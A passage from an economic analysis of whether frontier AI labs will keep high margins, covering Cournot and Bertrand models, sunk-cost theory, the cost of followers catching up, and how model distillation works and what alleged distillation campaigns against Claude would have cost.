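Amodei named the Cournot equilibrium as the reason three firms would not compete their margins away. In the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot's model, published in 1838, each firm chooses how much to supply, and the price settles where customers will buy the total. For language models, the quantity is roughly the capacity to serve tokens. Demand is

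P = a − bQ

where P is the price, Q the total supply, a the price at which nobody buys, and b the rate at which the price falls as supply grows. With n identical firms and a marginal cost of c, Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, a handbook chapter, gives the outcome:

price = (a + nc) / (n + 1)

profit per firm before fixed cost = (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

If a = 100, b = 1 and c = 20, three firms supply 20 units each and the price is 40. A firm that supplied 21 would push the price down to 39 and earn 21 × 19 = 399, less than the 20 × 20 = 400 it earns by supplying 20. The extra unit sells for well above its cost, but it also lowers the price of the other 20. So each firm limits its output, without any agreement between them.

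| Firms | Price | Profit per firm before fixed cost | Same, in a market twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 711 | 1,422 |
| 3 | 40 | 400 | 800 |
| 4 | 36 | 256 | 512 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 178 | 356 |
| 6 | 31.4 | 131 | 261 |

The fixed cost determines how many firms survive. If it is 300, three firms can each cover it, but if a fourth entered, each of the four would lose 44. A fixed cost of 700 leaves room for two firms, and 1,000 for only one. With three firms and a fixed cost of 300, each firm takes in 800, spends 400 serving customers and keeps 100 after its fixed cost. Its gross margin is 50% and its final profit is 12.5% of revenue, which is about what Amodei means by moderate.

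#### Whether capacity is really fixed

Firms that sell language models do post prices, and if identical firms compete on price with unlimited capacity, the price falls to marginal cost. But *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) showed that, under mild assumptions about demand, Cournot's answer still holds if two firms first decide how much to produce, then see each other's quantities, and then compete on price. Neither firm gains much by undercutting the other, because it could not serve the customers it won.

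Data centres seem to fit this, since laboratories reserve them far ahead. But the commitment has to be binding. Boccard and Wauthy (2000), in *Bertrand competition and Cournot outcomes*, extended the result to more than two firms and let each one produce beyond its capacity at an extra cost per unit. The Cournot outcome is certain if that extra cost exceeds the Cournot price. In 2026 it probably did not, because Anthropic could earn more from the capacity it rented from SpaceX than it paid in rent. A laboratory that ran short could therefore still profit from buying more.

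Unlike a factory, a laboratory can also increase its output by diverting compute from research. If research uses half its compute, the laboratory can double what it sells without buying more chips, though its progress will slow. Both points suggest that competition could push prices lower than the Cournot formula implies.

Amodei limits capacity because demand might arrive a year late, whereas firms in Cournot's model do so because more supply would lower the price. The effect on prices is similar while demand is hard to predict, but once it becomes predictable, only Cournot's reason for limiting capacity remains.

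#### What differences between models add

If capacity turns out to be flexible, differences between products can still keep prices up. Polo gives a formula for firms that compete on price with products that are partial substitutes. Let s measure how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For three firms the price is

(a(1 − s) + c(1 + s)) / 2

With the same a and c as before, s = 0.5 gives a price of 40, the same as in the Cournot model with three firms. The price falls to 24 at s = 0.9 and to the marginal cost of 20 when products are identical. Either differentiated models or scarce capacity would therefore be enough to support Amodei's case for moderate margins. If Narayanan and Kapur are right that models are nearly interchangeable, his case depends on scarce capacity.

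All the firms in these formulas are the same size, unlike the real ones. Polo also describes markets in which a leader faces followers who can enter and leave freely. When the leader cuts its costs, it sells more and some followers leave, but the price stays the same. Such a market could end up with a single firm, with no change in price until the last followers had left.

### Why a larger market may not hold more firms

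Spending on AI is growing very fast, but in the example a bigger market has room for more frontier laboratories only if the fixed cost grows more slowly than the market. Setting b to 0.5 doubles the market, because twice as many units sell at any given price. If the fixed cost stays at 300, five firms survive and the price falls to 33.3. If it doubles to 600, only three survive and the price is 40 again. If it triples to 900, two are left.

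In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why fixed costs might grow with a market. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back by leaving the market. Technology determines some sunk costs, such as the cost of building the smallest efficient factory. Firms choose others, such as advertising and research, to make customers prefer their product. Sutton called these endogenous sunk costs. In a larger market, a better product earns more revenue, so every firm spends more on improving its own. This extra spending keeps the market's growth from making room for new firms.

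Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, find that when the sunk cost is fixed, the number of firms is the square root of the ratio of market size to that cost, so a market four times as large holds twice as many firms. Above a critical size, firms begin to compete on quality and their number can fall. In the paper's numerical example, the number of firms peaks at just over three. Customers still gain as the market grows, because quality rises faster than price.

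Polo presents a simple model in which advertising decides market shares, and research could play the same part. A firm that spends twice as much as a rival gets 2ᵍ times as many customers, where g measures how strongly customers respond. If g is 1 or less, the number of firms keeps rising as the market grows. If g is between 1 and 2, the number never exceeds

g / (g − 1)

however large the market becomes. The limit is three firms when g is 1.5 and four when g is 1.33, so Amodei's forecast corresponds to a fairly narrow range. At 1.2 there would be room for six firms, and at 2 for only two.

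Suppose g is 1.5 and customers bring in $90 billion a year after the cost of serving them. Three firms would each earn $30 billion of this and spend all of it on research. If the $90 billion doubled, each would earn and spend $60 billion. In either market, a fourth firm would leave every firm spending more than it earned.

Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, also found support for most of his predictions. Where firms competed through advertising or research, minimum concentration was higher and fell more slowly as markets grew.

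In the older case of film, European producers at times supplied half of the American market in the 1900s. The American market then grew rapidly and spending on films escalated. Bakker's *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry* found that the eight companies that survived dominated international production and distribution from then on. Sutton's theory sets only a minimum for concentration, so the number of firms depends on the industry, and film's eight was well above three or four.

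The market for language models looks like one of this kind. Korinek and Vipra counted seven updates to GPT-4 in less than 20 months, and OpenAI repeatedly released one soon after a rival took first place on a public leaderboard.

#### How much of the entry cost is sunk

The $100 billion in Amodei's example overstates the barrier to entry, because a newcomer could recover part of it if it left. In the extreme case Polo describes, which economists call a contestable market, a newcomer can resell its equipment at full value. It can then enter whenever prices are high and leave without a loss, so even a single seller has to keep its price close to average cost.

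Data centres currently come close to meeting this condition, since their owners can rent them to the leading laboratories, as SpaceX does. A failed laboratory could not recover its research spending this way. Most of the sunk cost of entry is therefore research, training and skilled people's time, and that cost would fall if newcomers could copy the leaders' results.

#### Whether research absorbs the profit

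Sutton's theory supports Amodei's forecast of a few firms better than his forecast of moderate profits. In the $90 billion example, three firms survive, but they spend everything they earn on research. Amodei answers that research has diminishing returns. If his $100 billion firm raised research from 50% of its compute to 70%, it could train a model with 1.4 times as much compute, but he thinks that model would be only slightly better. On his figures, moving that $20 billion from serving customers to research would cut revenue by $60 billion and turn a $50 billion profit into a $10 billion loss.

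Dwarkesh Patel was not convinced. He pointed out that a laboratory gains a lot from spending more if its competitor is doing so. The commercial benefit depends on how many customers a better model attracts, which could be many even if the technical improvement is small. Dylan Patel's forecast in August that laboratories would shift compute from customers to research also conflicts with Amodei's stable split. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the shift had already begun over the previous three months.

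### Whether margins outlast the lead

Dwarkesh Patel's main objection was that a laboratory can charge only for the difference between its model and the next best one. If it stopped training new models, he said, it might make a profit for two months and then lose its margin. Treating each model as a separate business is therefore misleading, because the cost of training the next model is part of the cost of selling the current one. He concluded that Amodei's equilibrium depends on progress continuing forever, because once the leader stopped improving, the others would catch up and the price would fall.

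Amodei replied that this does not follow. Training budgets could level off while algorithms kept improving, so each model would cost about as much as the one before. And in other industries with high entry costs, such as cloud computing, a few firms earn steady profits without a permanent technical lead. He had similarly told Collison that if progress suddenly ended, companies would have wasted the money spent on the last, largest models, but the business would carry on at its earlier scale.

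OpenAI's GPT-5 gave some support to the objection. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI took in $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference during the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model. The remaining $2 billion did not cover the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the release. At $500 million a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to cover that spending, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. All three researchers work at Epoch AI, which has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

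The estimate depends on which research counts towards GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues chose a short period and acknowledge that the choice is partly arbitrary, since some of the work also went into later models. Margins have also improved. If each dollar spent on inference had brought in five dollars of revenue, as in Dylan Patel's highest estimate for Anthropic in 2026, the same $4 billion of inference spending would have recovered the $5 billion spent on research in little more than a month. But research budgets have grown since then, so the developer of a current model has more to recover.

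Amodei's reply holds only if matching the leaders' existing models remains expensive. In the Cournot example, three firms can keep charging 40 even though none has a better product, because a fourth couldn't recover the full fixed cost of 300. But if a follower could match last year's best model for 100, seven firms could cover their costs and the price would fall to 30. As Patel argues, the three leaders would then need newer models to justify spending 300.

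### If AI systems can build the models

Amodei raised one argument against his own forecast. If AI models become able to build new models by themselves, that ability could spread through the economy until anyone could build anything and no company had a lasting advantage. He thought this would turn the whole economy, including AI, into a commodity market, but long after the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

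Patel suspected that it might happen to AI first, because AI research depends unusually heavily on raw intelligence, which such systems would make abundant. Improvements in algorithms also already spread faster than almost any other technology. Amodei answered that parts of AI research are slower than coding, and that once models build their successors, they will speed up everything else at about the same pace. He also worried that economic growth might reach 50% in Silicon Valley and the places socially connected to it, but be much slower elsewhere. Such a gap would be odd if the knowledge spread as easily as his counter-argument assumes.

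Cheap AI researchers would lower only part of the fixed cost, because they would still need chips to test their ideas. The cost of those chips would protect the leaders for as long as a rival has to repeat the leaders' experiments to match their models.

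## The case for many sellers and thin margins

A Google memo from April 2023 was one of the first arguments that language models would become a commodity. Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it. Meta's Llama had leaked a month earlier, and outsiders were already turning it into chat assistants for a few hundred dollars at most. Berkeley's Koala cost $100 to train. When its makers compared it with ChatGPT, users preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

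Sernau predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. Customers paid OpenAI $10 billion in one quarter of 2026, so either the free models weren't good enough or buyers also wanted something else. The $100 also covered only the last step of training, since Meta had already paid to train the underlying model. More recent versions of the argument rely less on hobbyists and more on economics.

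### How a price war removes the profit

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the mechanism in 1883, in a review of Cournot's work. Suppose two firms have each spent $1 billion developing equally good models. Serving a million tokens costs either firm $2, and customers want 1,000 trillion tokens. If both charge $4 per million, they split the market, and each earns $1 billion above its serving costs, exactly enough to recover its development costs.

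If one firm cuts its price to $3.99, every customer moves to it and it earns $1.99 billion. The other firm would rather charge $3.98 than sell nothing. Each further cut is profitable for the firm that makes it until the price reaches $2. At that price, both firms cover the cost of serving customers, but neither recovers any of the $1 billion it spent on development. The firms still cut prices because that money is already spent. Two sellers are therefore enough to eliminate the profit, and a third would not lower the price further, a result economists call the Bertrand paradox.

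Narayanan and Kapur accept that real firms usually escape this outcome, but think inference fits Bertrand's assumptions unusually well. Buyers can compare models on hundreds of public benchmarks, where the best ones have similar scores near the top. Apple, by contrast, keeps its margins high by advertising qualities nobody can measure rather than processor speeds. The laboratories also have similar costs, which would converge further if progress slowed and serving customers became the main expense. Laboratories can serve customers almost anywhere, so they lack the local monopolies that let railways charge more.

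Besides low switching costs, Narayanan and Kapur list the freedom to change prices, but that freedom could also keep prices high. Firms in Bertrand's model set their prices once, whereas real sellers change them repeatedly, and a laboratory that expects its rivals to match any cut within a day gains little by cutting. Railways and utilities sometimes kept prices high through an understanding that rivals would match any cut. Narayanan and Kapur reply that the leading laboratories could not do the same, because sellers of slightly weaker models would take their customers.

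The effect of those weaker models on prices depends on the work. In July 2026 Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compared using a frontier model for everyday tasks to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and said cheaper ones could cost up to 50 times less, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the option of switching to open-weight models limits what closed sellers can charge, even if no customer switches.

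However, *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, found heavy use of expensive models such as Claude Sonnet. Some open models attracted little use even at prices near zero because developers did not find them reliable enough. Bertrand's result therefore seems to hold better for routine work than for difficult work.

### The revenue that thin margins would require

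Narayanan and Kapur calculate that selling more tokens at thin margins would not let the AI industry recover its investment. They expect investment in AI infrastructure to reach $4–8 trillion by the early 2030s. Recovering that within five years would require $0.8–1.6 trillion in annual profit, or $16–32 trillion in annual revenue at a 5% net margin. The lower revenue figure is about 150 times OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at their third-quarter rate, and the higher one is more than a quarter of the world's current economic output.

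The calculation probably counts the investment twice. Net margin is the share of revenue that remains after all costs, including depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the price of a data centre over its life. A company with a net margin of 5% has therefore already recovered that year's share of its investment. If owners write off $4 trillion over five years, or $0.8 trillion a year, and spend another $0.8 trillion a year on electricity, staff and everything else, annual revenue of about $1.7 trillion would cover their costs and leave a 5% margin. That is about a tenth of $16 trillion, though still some 16 times the two companies' present revenue.

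The larger figure would be right if 5% were the margin before depreciation. This could happen if builders added far too much capacity and prices fell to little more than the cost of electricity. It happened to telecom companies after the late 1990s. Capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and roughly $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared.

### Following the leader at a discount

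A price war needs at least two sellers with comparable models. Goldstein and Salib argue that any leading firm will soon have such a rival, because a follower can build nearly the same model for much less money.

They argue partly that training compute has diminishing returns. If a model made 10% fewer errors each time its developer used ten times as much compute, a firm with a tenth of the leader's budget would have a model that made only 11% more errors, and could sell it at a much lower price. Customers may still pay far more for the better model, as Anthropic's revenue per megawatt suggests.

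Goldstein and Salib also expect the cost of reaching any given level of capability to keep falling. They use an estimate that it halves every eight months, and compare this with a 19th-century railway whose rivals saw the price of laying the same track halve every eight months. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train. DeepSeek reported spending a little over $5 million on the training run for V3, a better model released 21 months after GPT-4. SemiAnalysis objected that this figure leaves out the cost of research, but Goldstein and Salib reply that the next follower can repeat the run without repeating the research.

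With a halving time of H months, a follower that is L months behind needs this share of the leader's original cost:

2^(−L/H)

If H is eight months, a follower 16 months behind pays 25% of what the leader paid, while one four months behind still pays 71%. The falling cost of training can therefore explain cheap imitation after a year or more, but not why some followers catch up within a few months.

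#### Newer estimates of the halving time

The eight-month figure is from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The exact estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses that analysis as one of four sources, but most newer estimates are faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year.

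In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the available estimates and settled on algorithmic progress of tenfold a year, which would halve the compute needed to reach a given score about every 3.6 months. Ho gave an 80% chance that the figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold, but said the guess might change from day to day. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, looked only at models that reached a given score with less compute than any before them. The table shows how much of the leader's compute a follower would need under each estimate.

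| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | 4 months behind | 6 months behind | 16 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 71% | 59% | 25% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 55% | 41% | 9% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 46% | 32% | 5% |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60-fold | 26% | 13% | 0.4% |

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chips also give about 49% more performance per dollar each year, which takes another 12% off the bill over four months. Even so, on Ho's best guess, a follower four months behind would save only a little more than half the bill.

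DeepSeek appears to have saved much more compute. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 nearly matched it four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about a tenth of o1's, though the figure for o1 is speculative. If better efficiency alone explained a tenfold drop in four months, compute requirements would be falling a thousandfold a year, which is implausibly fast. DeepSeek must have had some other advantage, perhaps from working out OpenAI's method from public information or from training on the outputs of other companies' models.

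Estimates of rapid efficiency gains, such as Ho's, may already include some of this copying. Researchers usually count the compute used to train the small model but leave out what its developer, or a rival, used to train the larger model it was distilled from, so distillation looks like an improvement in efficiency.

#### Limits on catching up

Many followers have very little compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage, though copying may shrink it several-fold. Copying a method also takes time. A follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own.

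Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older one. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in small runs and 26 times less in runs with 30 times as much compute. A small follower would therefore gain less from adopting such a design than the leader did.

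Good methods also spread unevenly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. But it also found that technical progress had its largest effects behind the frontier, where developers fit existing abilities into smaller, cheaper models. The follower firms that Goldstein and Salib describe compete in that part of the market.

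The railway comparison leaves out how fast the leaders' spending grows. The cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold each year, so a follower that spends $100 million this year to stay six months behind would need to spend $350 million next year to avoid falling further behind.

If several followers offer equally good models, Bertrand's argument applies to them too, and none recovers even its reduced training cost. Someone else, such as an advertising business, a government or a patient investor, then has to pay for training. Firms that only host open-weight models have no training cost to recover, so the market could have hundreds of sellers but only a few model developers.

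### What a lead is worth

Suppose a model cost $1 billion and the developer's lead over its rivals brings in an extra $400 million of gross profit a month. The developer breaks even if the lead lasts two and a half months. It comes out $600 million ahead if the lead lasts four months and loses $200 million if it lasts two.

By Sevilla and colleagues' estimates, GPT-5 failed this test. The test also gets harder as models become more expensive, because the extra profit must grow as fast as the cost of training unless the lead lasts longer. If the next model costs $3.5 billion and its lead again lasts four months, it has to bring in $875 million a month in extra profit.

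Some leads probably last much longer than others. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agentic. In each, one laboratory jumped ahead with a new approach and the others worked out how to match it. A laboratory might lose money on several minor improvements and earn it back on one new method that rivals take a year to reproduce. The example also assumes that all the extra profit ends on one day, but some customers would be slow to leave.

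### Who would pay for the next model

If a lead does not earn back what it cost, the leading firms have no reason to keep investing, and followers would soon have nothing new to copy. Goldstein and Salib respond by citing Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Aghion and Howitt argue that innovation is fastest when firms face enough competition to keep them working but can still profit from what they invent. A patent similarly lets inventors profit by giving them a temporary monopoly. Goldstein and Salib think the AI market may already be close to the best balance, with about four firms at the frontier earning high profits for a few months before cheaper models take them away.

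But competition can also discourage innovation if rivals catch up too quickly. In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model of growth, an innovator earns monopoly profits only until the next innovation arrives, so the prospect of more research in future discourages research now. In the $1 billion example, a four-month lead is long enough to pay for innovation but a two-month lead is not, so whether firms innovate depends on how long rivals take to catch up.

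Goldstein and Salib also describe a future with much thinner margins. By 2045, four companies each take in $10 trillion a year, together about 6% of the world economy. Each keeps 1% as profit, or $100 billion, as much as Apple or Google earns today. Prices cover little more than energy and computing, so research would also have to come out of the $100 billion. At the current growth rate in costs of 3.5 times a year, a model that costs $1 billion now would have a successor costing more than $100 billion within four years.

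Something would have to change before then. Training costs could stop growing, or some of the leaders could drop out. If costs stopped growing, the best models would improve more slowly and followers would catch up. Narayanan and Kapur expect their price war at that point, and they think the laboratories will look for profit in products built on the models. If some leaders dropped out, the survivors would stay ahead for longer, since the firm that overtook GPT-5 was Google rather than a cheap imitator, and their profits could recover. That outcome would look more like Amodei's three or four firms than a commodity market.

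In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) expects a commodity market "more like the electricity grid than like a monopoly search engine", with several suppliers, prices near cost, and most of the benefit going to users. His main evidence is that DeepSeek reported training R1 for under $6 million, when Amodei had projected $5–10 billion for frontier models of 2025 and 2026. This compares a follower's training run with a forecast for the leaders, so it supports the claim that imitation is cheap but is weak evidence about the cost of developing the leading models.

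The electricity grid is also an awkward example of competition. Grogan himself notes that early utilities earned a regulated margin on transmission. Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's at Princeton, thinks regulation was the main reason that railway, electricity and telecom companies kept so little of the value they created. If Kshirsagar is right, cheap electricity is poor evidence that competition alone would make tokens cheap.

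## What distillation copies and what it leaves out

The forecast of thin margins depends on followers matching the leaders for much less money, and distillation is the most debated way to do that. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The practice threatens their profits only when the student belongs to a competitor, so its effect on the market depends on how much of the leader's spending a competitor can avoid by distilling.

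### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a student to match all of the teacher's probabilities instead of only showing it the correct answer. They worked on image and speech recognition, but the method carries over to text. The conversion is

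pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of option i and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher has to complete "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a score of 10, Sydney 6 and banana 0.

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.004% |
| 4 | 69% | 25% | 6% |

At a temperature of 1, a student would learn little except that Canberra is right. At 4, it also learns that Sydney is a much more reasonable mistake than banana. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which here is

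loss = −(1 − w) T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − w log q(correct)

The teacher's probabilities at the raised temperature are pᵢ, and the student's are qᵢ. The last term rewards the student for giving the correct answer at a temperature of 1, and Hinton and colleagues got the best results when its weight, w, was small. Raising the temperature weakens the first term's effect on the student by a factor of about T², so they multiplied that term by T² to compensate.

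"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made only 74 after training to match the large one's probabilities. In a second experiment, the small network's training images included no 3s. After a correction for its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

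### Learning from text alone

Companies that sell closed models usually keep these probabilities to themselves. GPT and Gemini generally return only text, as *EvoOPD* (2026), a paper on distilling from such models, points out. A competitor therefore collects answers and trains the student to predict them, a method that Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed for machine translation. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

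loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability the student gives to each token after reading the prompt and all the tokens before it. This is the ordinary way to train a language model, except that another model wrote the text.

With enough answers to the same prompt, the student could still work out the teacher's probabilities from how often each answer appears. But in the Australian example, a competitor would have to send the prompt about 56 times to see "Sydney" once and about 22,000 times to see "banana" once.

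The lost detail may not matter much on a narrow task. Kim and Rush trained their student on only the teacher's best translation of each sentence. For translation between German and English, the teacher gave that best translation an average probability of just 1.3%. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher and translated almost as well. *SODA* (2026) treats training on the teacher's text as the standard way to distill closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

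### Grading the student's own attempts

A student that has only read a teacher's answers has seen few mistakes. When it makes one of its own halfway through a long problem, it is in a situation that its training examples never covered. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer. The teacher then goes through it and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training minimises the average, over the student's own answers, of

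Σₜ [log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. A token on which they agree adds nothing. If the student gave a token 30% and the teacher gives it 0.3%, it adds log 100, or about 4.6, and training pushes the student away from it.

*On-Policy Distillation*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, contrasts on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, a student model that gives the answer 21 learns that it is wrong, but not which step caused the error. A teacher model's score for every token shows where the student went wrong. According to the blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026), the company found on-policy distillation 50–100 times as efficient as reinforcement learning. The post also describes the scores as unreliable on long tasks. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation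 of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the company repeated the training method of Alibaba's Qwen3 using a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning would have needed.

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get these, but closed models' APIs generally don't provide them. A good open-weight model may therefore be a more useful teacher than a slightly better closed one. Fu, Huang and colleagues note that several Chinese developers, including those of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, already use this method or something close to it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that it works only if teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student has not already learned, so a higher score alone does not make a model a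 good teacher.

Researchers have also found substitutes that need only text. In *EvoOPD*, the teacher reads the student's answers and writes diagnoses and corrections. The student then tries again without help, and a program marks the new attempts right or wrong. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student for answers that this model classified as the teacher's.

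### What students have learned in experiments

Koala, the $100 chat assistant that did well against ChatGPT in 2023, was built by this kind of imitation. Its makers soon published a much less hopeful study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers to 255 prompts as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

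The models did worse on tests with known answers than the crowd workers' judgements suggested. On questions about facts in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after it learned from ChatGPT's conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style. Before training, they used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81%. The crowd workers had mistaken confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

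The same model reached 27 after training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test. This closed nearly two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT on one narrow skill, whereas trying to imitate ChatGPT as a whole had closed none of it. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that companies with a lead in data, compute or algorithms were in the best position to keep their advantage.

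Their student models were small, and the imitation training used about a thousandth as much text as the original training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a more successful attempt. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 samples collected from its reasoning model R1. It also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a school mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a programming test (LiveCodeBench) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

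| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 40.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 16.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 32.9 | 49.9 |

Distillation clearly beat reinforcement learning for a model of this size, and it needed far less compute once R1 existed. But the copying was uneven. The smallest student model solved three times as many of the competition math problems as GPT-4o, a far larger model, but did much worse in programming and science.

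DeepSeek also had an advantage that a rival would lack, because it owned the teacher and could train its students on R1's full reasoning as well as its answers. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI hides its models' reasoning by default. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning but stopped, probably for fear of distillation.

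Newer claims of parity need the same caution as Koala's. Chi and colleagues reported that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. They used prompts from ordinary chat and had GPT-4o score the answers. In 2023, GPT-4's scores had followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', so style may also inflate the scores a model gives.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple worked out when distillation saves money. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. For a fixed amount of compute, distillation produced a better student than ordinary training if a teacher already existed and the compute stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Given enough data, ordinary training produced an equally good student. Ordinary training was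 the better choice for a developer that wanted only one student and had to train the teacher too.

A follower is in the favourable position because someone else has paid for the teacher. But Apple's students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, so these results probably overstate what a competitor can do with text alone. Past a certain point, a stronger teacher also made a small student worse, because the student could not match it.

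### What the answers would cost

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange produced 5,000 output tokens at $15 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 80 billion tokens and cost $1.2 million. Both assumptions could be well off. Lambert thinks 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange is plausible, which would raise the cost to between $2.4 million and $6 million.

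Anthropic has since made a larger accusation, attributing 28.8 million exchanges to operators connected with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts the total, including these, at 44.8 million or more. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts.

| Exchanges | Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at $15 per million |
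|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5,000 | 80 billion | $1.2 million |
| 16 million | 25,000 | 400 billion | $6 million |
| 44.8 million | 5,000 | 224 billion | $3.4 million |
| 44.8 million | 25,000 | 1.12 trillion | $16.8 million |

The largest of these sums is less than 2% of the $1 billion that Goldstein and Salib guessed for training GPT-5, and the smallest is about 0.1%. A distiller pays the same price per token as any other customer, but also gets some of the benefit of the research behind the model.

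The sums leave out input tokens, the cost of getting around Anthropic's restrictions, and the staff and chips needed to turn answers into a better model. That last step is hard, and Lambert writes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, for reasons they could not predict. Developers also discard many of the answers. For a follower, a better comparison may be the roughly $5 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's training run, and $1.2 million is nearly a quarter of that.

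The laboratories' shares of the total varied widely. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which would have cost $11,250 under the first set of assumptions. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He took the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax and the 3.4 million attributed to Moonshot more seriously, because Olmo 3's whole set of fine-tuning examples came to 20 billion tokens.

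### How much of the followers' progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, and neither offered a measurement.

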